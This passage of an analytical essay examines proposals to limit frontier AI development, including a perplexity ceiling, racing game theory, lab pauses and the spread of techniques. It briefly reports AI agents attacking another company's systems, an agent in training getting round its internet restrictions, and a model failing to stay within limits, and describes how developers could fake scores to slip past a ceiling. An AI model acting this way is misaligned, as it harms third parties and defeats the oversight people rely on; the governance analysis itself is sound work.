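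A fixed ceiling on compute allows more capability each year, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount. The usual count also leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes Tenobrus, a pseudonymous employee of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Tenobrus has doubts about perplexity as a measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

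### A ceiling on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to measure the results of pre-training. He argued that developers should publish their models' perplexity and agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements.

Before each token of a test text, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Let *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ be the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next. Then

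log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. Suppose the text has four tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The natural logarithms are about −0.69, −1.39, −0.22 and −0.92. They add up to −3.22, so the log-perplexity is about 0.80 and the perplexity about 2.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

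OpenAI reports log-perplexity for its base models, meaning the models right after pre-training. The middle column below converts each figure into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
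| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | above 45% | "transformative" skills in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | further new capabilities, which he cannot name |

These small differences compound with each token. Over a 100-token passage, a model at 0.76 assigns the correct text about ten billion times the probability that a model at 0.99 does.

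Raschka explains the unit for these figures with natural logarithms, as in the formula above; base-2 logarithms would make every figure about 1.44 times as large. The figures measure how well OpenAI's models predict code from the company's internal codebase, which it keeps out of the training data. Pachocki chose this measure because OpenAI relies on it most. He concedes that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. It is an open question how closely scores on ordinary prose, or on another company's code, would follow the same trend.

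The recent pace of progress makes the proposal urgent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores OpenAI disclosed, leaving out its latest internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, developers would get from 0.76 to the window of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five or six months, compared with around three years at the older rate. However, the steeper line covers less than a year. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, according to thezvi, who doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

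Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and computing, and a smaller part to automation, but he expects that to change. After a model at about 0.76 began answering open questions in mathematics one after another, he came to think that AI might do the same in pre-training research as soon as 2027. AI would also help with safety research, but probably not fast enough to make the full acceleration safe. A perplexity ceiling would then have a clear advantage over a compute ceiling, because if an AI system discovers a way to train a much better model on the same chips, perplexity falls even though training compute stays the same.

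He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before exceeding it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI has also included the idea in Altman and Brockman's two principles. The first is an evolving limit on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and the second is a demonstration of sufficient safeguards before each capability threshold. The company considers perplexity, alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for the thresholds and calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". It wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

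The measure fits the second principle better than the first. A limit set relative to people needs a useful human score for comparison, and next-token prediction does not provide one. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested people at the task in 2022 and found them consistently worse than even fairly small language models. By this measure, machines passed people years ago, well before they could do most human work. Developers would have to decide by other means which score corresponds to "too far above people", and revise it whenever the link between perplexity and ability changed.

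### What a perplexity ceiling would let through

That link has already shifted once. Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure, the most serious being that it misses advances outside pre-training. Reasoning at length before answering can make a model far more capable without changing its base model's perplexity. thezvi points out that log-perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. If developers had adopted a limit slightly below GPT-4's log-perplexity in 2023, it might have allowed nearly all of that progress.

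Running a model for longer can raise its ability without changing its weights. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 10% of its attempts, and a program can check whether an attempt has worked. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Reasoning at length differs in detail, but it also uses extra computation to produce better answers. A developer that had reached the ceiling could therefore keep improving its products for years, with better harnesses and more thinking time, without breaking the agreement. This could be a merit, since customers would still benefit, but the ceiling would limit one source of danger and leave others to the "other measurements", which nobody has yet specified.

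Another weakness is that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that those capabilities would appear at those scores, and he cannot say what will appear at 0.68. thezvi adds that mathematical skill and perplexity may have improved together only because the models were improving overall. If so, holding perplexity constant might not limit mathematical skill. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

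The lowest achievable log-perplexity is also unknown. It can't be zero, because no model can predict a programmer's every choice of variable name. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.60, but only a quarter if it is 0.40. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum. If so, a series of limits set at equal intervals would allow a bigger jump in ability at each step.

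Comparing companies is difficult too, because developers train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, the logarithms of their predicted probabilities might add up to −240 for both. But if one model divides the file into 300 tokens and the other into 250, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.96. Raschka suggests bits per byte as a fairer unit when tokens differ, which would give both models about 0.35. Developers would still need a common test text, which partners can share. thezvi reports that Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and published a log-perplexity of 0.819, which is directly comparable because both companies use the same tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called its access to the test set a special case.

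Developers could also fake the score, a difficulty Pachocki does not list. Until now, they have wanted a low score and have had every reason to measure it honestly for their own use. Under a ceiling, a developer that wants to keep going needs a high score, which is easy to produce. For example, it could alter a model to give each token 90% of its original probability and spread the other 10% thinly over the whole vocabulary. This adds about 0.105 to the log-perplexity, enough to turn a forbidden 0.70 into a permitted 0.80, and the model's first choice for each token stays the same. A developer could also get a poor score on code by leaving code out of pre-training and teaching it afterwards. To notice either trick, an inspector would need access to the model and to some record of its training.

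The Business Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki did not name an initial limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the milestone for passing the limit, how to measure it and who would verify it are all undecided. If the milestone is easy, the limit will delay nobody, but if nobody ever finds a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the limit will become permanent unless developers abandon it.

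A ceiling also blocks useful abilities along with dangerous ones. By OpenAI's figures, skills in cybersecurity and mathematics both emerged below 0.8, so a ceiling at 0.8 might have prevented the mathematical results as well as the cyberattacks. With Aguirre's tools, developers can at least choose which abilities to build.

### Machines that are too dumb

All of these limits assume that a weaker machine is a safer one. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, disputed this in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), arguing that the real threat comes from machines that are too dumb. AI programs of the time were good at narrow tasks, and people who saw one perform well tended to credit it with a general intelligence it didn't have. They might then trust it with decisions it couldn't handle.

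Bundy's point applies fairly strongly to artificial stupidity, which adds errors on purpose, and it also applies to capability ceilings. If hospitals and banks are going to use AI anyway, a ceiling could leave them with a model that makes mistakes a more capable one would avoid.

The usual argument for limiting capability is that a less capable system does less harm and leaves people able to correct its mistakes. In 2018 one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to identify her correctly. The company suspended its tests, and investigators determined what had gone wrong. The car did not try to prevent the suspension or the investigation, whereas a superhuman system with the wrong goal might resist correction, and people might not get a second chance.

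That is a good reply for cars, but whether it holds for other machines depends on what they control. In 1960 an American early-warning radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles when it had probably detected sunlight reflected off clouds, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Both systems were far less intelligent than any person, but if either had been authorized to launch a counterattack by itself, the harm would have been large and irreversible. So limiting capability makes mistakes recoverable only if people also limit what they let weak machines decide. Limiting capability does more against the danger that Bundy set aside, of a machine that works competently against the people trying to stop it.

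Surveys suggest that experts prefer testing and outside scrutiny, and that they support conditional limits more than one might expect from the debate. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible practices for leading developers. On average, respondents agreed with all of them, including pausing development if a developer detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities. About 98% supported safety restrictions on how people use models, and the same share supported testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment. These restrictions limit the use of a model that already exists, and the pause would begin only after a test had found dangerous capabilities.

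Risto Uuk and colleagues surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). The three that stood out were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, independent audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. None of these directly restricts a model's capabilities. Both surveys collected opinions on measures that mostly had little or no track record, and both predate the perplexity ceiling proposal. A developer could carry out most of the favoured measures without waiting for its rivals, though it would lose time to them if an audit delayed a release.

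## Why competitors find it hard to hold back

A developer that delays a release for an audit may lose nothing if its rivals are a year behind, but it could lose its best customers if they are only a week behind. Step 4 of the argument against restraint, that competition rewards whoever doesn't hold back, depends on how that loss compares with the danger of going ahead without the delay. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can make the comparison exact, but it requires numerical estimates of things that can't be measured.

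### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers can each either hold back or race to build a superhuman system. The payoffs are made up. If both hold back, they sell weaker systems and get 6 each. If only one races, it wins 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and so expects 5. But if at least one races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe, which is worth −20 to each.

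A developer that races against a restrained rival gets 10 with probability 1 − *p* and −20 with probability *p*, so it expects

10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*.

The same method gives the rest of the table, which shows the payoff to the developer choosing a row.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | −20*p* |
| Race | 10 − 30*p* | 5 − 25*p* |

If the rival races, racing is always better than holding back, because the catastrophe may happen anyway and a racer at least has a chance of the prize. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when 10 − 30*p* is more than 6, or *p* is below about 13%.

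When *p* is below 13%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At *p* = 5%, for example, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and expect 3.75 each, although they could have had 6 each if both had held back. Promises don't help, because each would break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep theirs.

At *p* = 20%, racing against a restrained rival is worth only 4, so neither developer wants to be the first to race. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. Mutual racing, worth 0 to each, is also an equilibrium, and two developers who distrust each other can end up there even though both would prefer mutual restraint. To avoid that outcome, each mainly needs assurance that the other will hold back.

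The table also shows how confident a developer must be that its rival will hold back. Let *q* be the probability one developer assigns to the other holding back. At *p* = 20%, compared with racing, holding back gains 2 if the rival does the same (6 against 4) and loses 4 if the rival races (−4 against 0). Holding back is the better choice when 2*q* is more than 4(1 − *q*), so *q* has to be above 67%. At *p* = 15%, the developer needs to be 89% confident in its rival, and at *p* = 50% only 19%. Evidence that AI is dangerous therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, even if it doesn't make the developers more trustworthy.

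But that evidence has to convince both developers. If one puts *p* at 10% and the other at 20%, the first will race regardless. If the second knows this, it will race too, even though it thinks the race is a terrible idea.

The table favours racing by assuming that the chance of catastrophe is *p* whether one developer races or both do. A second racer probably adds to the danger, because each has less time for precautions. Suppose the chance is 20% with one racer. A developer facing a determined racer then gets −4 by holding back, and it gets less than that by racing if the chance with two racers is above 36%. So whether a developer should race when its rival does depends on how much the second racer raises the chance of catastrophe.

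### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how much precaution teams take when they race to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability, and the team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and that team's safety level is the probability that the AI does not cause a disaster. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, everyone faces a 30% chance of disaster.

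In the model, a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. The value of a rival's safe victory depends on a parameter called enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and at 1 it values that victory no more than a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own level to just under 0.2. The second team will do this because it prefers a one-in-five chance of a safe victory to defeat, which it values at zero. The leader can foresee this, so it cuts its own safety level to 0.3. The second team could then draw level only by abandoning all precautions, and the chance of disaster is 70%. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose without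 giving the second team a reason to overtake is its lead divided by the enmity, up to the maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6.

More teams can raise the danger because they tend to shrink the leader's advantage. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an average of one third with two teams and one sixth with five. If each team also thinks a rival's win would be as bad as a disaster, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

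Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that knowing the teams' capabilities can also raise the chance of disaster. If neither team in this example knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 67%. The difference is larger when skill counts for more, as when capabilities range from 0 to 3. Teams that don't know any capabilities then take every precaution and avoid disaster entirely, because cutting safety a little would only slightly improve their chance of winning. If they know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster averages about 30%, because in a close race the team that is slightly behind knows how much safety it must give up to win.

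AI developers publish test scores and can try each other's products, so they are closer to full knowledge of each other's capabilities than to ignorance. If they also published perplexity, as Pachocki proposes, they would know even more about the size of the gap between them. That is a drawback of the proposal, but developers may be unable to agree on a limit without this information.

The model describes a single race with no second chances, in which teams cannot sign an agreement, learn from a rival's accident or slow a rival down. Under these assumptions, it predicts that a leader will take precautions only up to roughly the value of its lead. This prediction can be tested against the developers' behaviour.

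### The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Both models assume that winning the race brings a prize. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument the beliefs that would lead a state to race for superintelligence. These are that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, one that overcomes even nuclear deterrence, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. They then try to show that the same beliefs make racing a mistake.

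If so, a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to attack the project before it is complete. Katzke and Futerman consider how the leading state might avoid such an attack. Its rival might not have noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there is no race. The leading state could work in secret, but data centres of the necessary size are hard to hide. Or the rival might believe that it can still win, but then the race is close and leaves no time to spare for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem either. If spies can steal the work, the lead disappears, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to use force.

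A state that avoids war still has to control what it builds. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires a very sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But safety methods are most likely to fail during a sudden leap. Even a system that stays under control would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their fellow citizens that it gives their country over others, so an American project that set out to defend democracy could make a coup at home much easier.

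They conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, like the game above with *p* over 13%. In their example, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its restrained rival gets 0. By choosing these figures, they assume their conclusion more than they support it, since nobody disputes that states should cooperate if winning alone is worth so little. Their case therefore depends on the three dangers, and a government that thought it could manage those dangers would assign different payoffs.

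Katzke and Futerman also show why a state might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, and that this would be as bad as losing control itself, whether China lost control or came to dominate everyone else. The United States will then choose to build, because 10% is the smaller risk. But if an agreement could bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, the same reasoning would favour holding back.

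Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion by revising a prisoner's dilemma one step at a time. In the original game, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, winning alone 4, mutual racing 2 and losing 0. They first lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because alignment would remove only one of the catastrophic risks they list. Reducing the others, which include deliberate misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines, depends on legislation and diplomacy, which are hard to speed up. Racing would also weaken safety research, because a test that finds a system dangerous is of little use to a developer that would lose the race by stopping.

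Then they lower the value of winning alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would dominate. A country whose AI is fifteen steps ahead of its rival's might well dominate, but a country one step ahead might not, and theft, copying and sabotage all make a long lead hard to keep. Winning alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint, and they say racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

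That holds only for strict dominance. With these payoffs, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need their further claim that cooperation brings its own benefits, such as shared safety research, to break the tie. They ask readers to consider the order of the payoffs and not their size, but here the order depends on a difference too small for anyone to estimate.

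Their better argument is that a state that races convinces its rival that restraint is hopeless, so believing a race is inevitable can bring one about. In 2025 they denied that the United States and China were in such a race, noting that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and that many frontier models were open-weight. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think this is never certain.

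### The reply about authoritarian states

People who favour racing mostly argue that losing to a dictatorship would be worse, not that racing is safe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he asks how national power would change if a country of ten million people appeared, each as capable as a Nobel Prize winner in any field. He expects such a country to speed up science and the economy, and probably to improve intelligence analysis and control swarms of drones.

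If a government without elections or a free press is the first to build AI more capable than people, its rule may never end. Dictatorships have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on crowds, or officials stopped cooperating, or a dictator died without a capable successor. A state whose police and administrators are machines would be much less exposed to these risks. It might also be able to rule other countries for as long as it liked, and they would have no later chance to correct the mistake of holding back.

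An agreement would also bind the two sides unequally. American developers work in view of journalists, courts, shareholders and employees who may talk. A secret programme in an authoritarian state has few such observers, so a promise to hold back might constrain only the country that would have used the technology less badly. If somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, the world may be safer with the most careful developer well ahead, because it would have time to stop and check its work. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this last point with a model in which a longer lead increases safety.

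In the two-player game, the argument changes the value of losing. If losing to the rival is as bad as catastrophe, it is worth −20 instead of 0. Racing against a restrained rival is still worthwhile only if *p* is below 13%, because the developer doesn't lose to such a rival whether it races or holds back. But at *p* = 20%, the developer must be 86% confident that its rival will hold back before doing so itself, up from 67%. The fear of an authoritarian victory is therefore a strong reason to demand proof of the other side's restraint and not to hold back without it, but it is no reason to race against a rival that really is holding back.

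It is also an argument for having a lead, which is different from an argument for speed, because a country can keep its lead by slowing its rival, for example by refusing to sell it advanced chips. In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies coordinate to limit the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives authoritarian states as one of his reasons. But he says that developers must slow down, while the United States keeps its export controls.

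Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But he also says that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. If only the Americans slowed down, a delay of a year or two would use up their whole lead and probably more. His plan therefore requires either Chinese cooperation or export controls tight enough to lengthen the lead by about as much as the delay.

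thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests. He also points out that the objection about authoritarian states applies to a pause that America undertakes without China. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition to a pause comes from competition and how much from his belief that AI can be built safely.

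### Pledges and pauses

Anthropic had tried holding back before. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, it finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and decided not to release it, partly because Amodei did not want to start a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In 2024 Amodei said he suspected the decision had been right, but called it "not totally clear-cut".

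Anthropic later adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to go beyond certain levels of capability until it had adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The old pledge had not depended on what rivals did. The new one is similar to the rule for the leading team in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, which gives up some of its lead to take more precautions and stops when it has no lead left.

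In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Its signatories include Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a stated capability are developed.

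The signatories risked little by signing, and the letter commits no company to anything. But in a trust dilemma, knowing what rivals believe is useful. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

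Within weeks OpenAI did stop some of its work, after its agents had attacked another company's systems. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship.

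OpenAI paused training again later that month, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions. The company said this pause did real harm to its competitive position, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

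Those decisions contradict Gao's remark if it means that nobody will ever stop alone. But OpenAI had reasons to stop that would apply even if it had no competitors and no concern about superintelligence. A company whose agents break into other people's computers may face lawsuits and lose customers. The pauses show that a developer will stop to fix a visible problem, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop because of a danger that has not yet appeared.

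Competing AI companies kept releasing models after Amodei's first essay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after it, on 22 September. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access, on 30 September. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security, but implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

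Governments preferred talks and voluntary promises. On 25 September, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and hold regular talks on the most advanced systems. China confirmed the talks but described their subject only as AI. Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a legally non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. These steps may build some of the assurance needed in a trust dilemma, but they did not require anyone to build more slowly.

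### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that moving staff to security work had helped it find and fix over 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

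Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, the delay would use up about half of its lead. It would use up between an eighth and a quarter of Anthropic's lead over a Chinese rival six to twelve months behind.

A delay also sets a developer back further than it used to. The research organisation METR spent several weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn and estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier at tasks with clear instructions and a clear result. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software developer's blog, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and says METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. On that range, a developer that stops for six weeks gives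 up as much progress on such tasks as it would have made in 8 to 18 weeks at the old pace. Outsiders can't check much of the estimate, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The second measure targets that acceleration. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable, although safety work may continue. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

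If a developer needs four months to produce each new model, a 14-day wait causes little delay, especially since the previous model can keep helping. The wait would matter more if AI systems began to build their successors in a few days. If each model had to help build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. Neither rule limits how much more capable each generation can be than the last. Anthropic's voluntary rule is therefore a weak limit on AI systems building their successors, a process that Amodei says does not yet fully exist. The legal version would be considerably stronger.

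Amodei wants everybody to follow the stricter rule. This fits the two-player game, since a company that waits alone bears the full disadvantage, while a law makes its American competitors wait too. It also fits a company that wants to burden its competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that rules made for firms with large legal teams let established firms write them and shut others out, and that Amodei doesn't say how to keep the regulator honest. Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares small firms but not a challenger about to catch up.

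Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The company can end them at any time. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI joined the call for guardrails on the same day, with Altman and Brockman proposing limits on superintelligence.

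### Whether outsiders can tell

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. No outsider saw the original date in November or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides when its safeguards are good enough, and its rule on the 14-day wait depends on its own distinction between capability research and safety research.

There is some independent reason to believe the delay happened. In October, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had put off pre-training a new model for more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, and Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something. But the prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors, and five weeks later Amodei presented it as an example for others to follow.

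Evaluators inside the company could check computer logs to see whether anybody had used a new model for forbidden research during the 14 days. Confirming that the company delayed training is harder, because that depends on what would otherwise have happened. Training might have slipped to January anyway if the chips had arrived late or an experiment had failed, and an evaluator would have to reconstruct the company's plans to find out. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, but thezvi reports that neither company has given evaluators as much access as an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

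Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so there is little sign that investors expected the delay to hurt the company. But funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock by the close that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the delay.

### How long restraint has lasted

In Amodei's theory of competition, which he calls the race to the top, a company adopts a responsible practice that attracts good recruits, and its rivals then copy the practice to compete for them. Events in 2026 give this some support. OpenAI's promise on evaluators followed Anthropic's almost at once, and the White House accord encouraged similar steps across the industry. But a company that adopts these practices gives up only some money and privacy, and need not fall behind in the race. The copying has not clearly extended to delays.

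Developers do hold back by themselves for short periods, and sometimes lose significant ground by doing so. Anthropic may have lost the most, in a case that attracted less attention than the November announcement. It kept its Mythos model from release between February and June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The 2026 pauses whose end dates are known lasted between about two weeks and four months, which is within the lead that a frontier developer might hope to have. No developer has yet shown that it will keep holding back after a rival has overtaken it and is carrying on.

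This agrees with the prediction that leaders use part of their lead to work on safety, but a single year with a handful of companies is a weak test. The pauses may also have ended when they did because the developers had fixed the problem that prompted them. January could provide a better test, if Anthropic finds that its safeguards are not ready and that a competitor has moved ahead. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if the safeguards are not ready, but he has not said what the company would do if a competitor had also moved ahead. The policy Anthropic adopted in February would leave it free to proceed in that case.

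## How fast techniques spread, and what that does to a limit

According to step 5 of the argument against restraint, even if Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and every other company at the frontier held back, developers behind them could still learn to build what the leaders had already built. Better methods would let them do it with less computing power. The leaders' restraint would protect people only until somebody caught up, so the value of a limit depends on how long that takes.

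### How a technique leaves the company that found it

Techniques spread most openly through publication. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training improvements used in two open-weight models: Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both companies described their methods in long technical reports that any rival can read.

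Unpublished know-how spreads when the people who have it change firms. They are not allowed to take documents with them, but they are likely to remember which experiments failed. John Schulman, for example, helped found OpenAI, then worked at Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines.

This know-how can greatly affect how efficiently a developer uses compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After allowing for training compute and release date, they estimated that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers. Two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by more than 40-fold. So a rival with enough chips may still lack the knowledge to use them well.

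Developers can make up part of the difference by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation therefore lets developers match an existing model with little additional compute, but it helps much less in going beyond that model.

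Once a developer releases a model's weights, others can use it without training their own. Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by how long they take to match a score that a closed model reached first. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. If open-weight developers tune their models to well-known tests more than the leading developers do, the real lag is somewhat longer.

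Theft is even faster, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole capability at once, without needing the training compute or any understanding of the methods. A ceiling on training doesn't prevent theft, so a limit also depends on how well the leaders guard the models they already have.

### The yearly gain in efficiency

A rival that has neither stolen nor downloaded the leader's model must train its own, and the compute needed to do so falls every year. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, algorithmic efficiency is improving by a factor of 3 per year.

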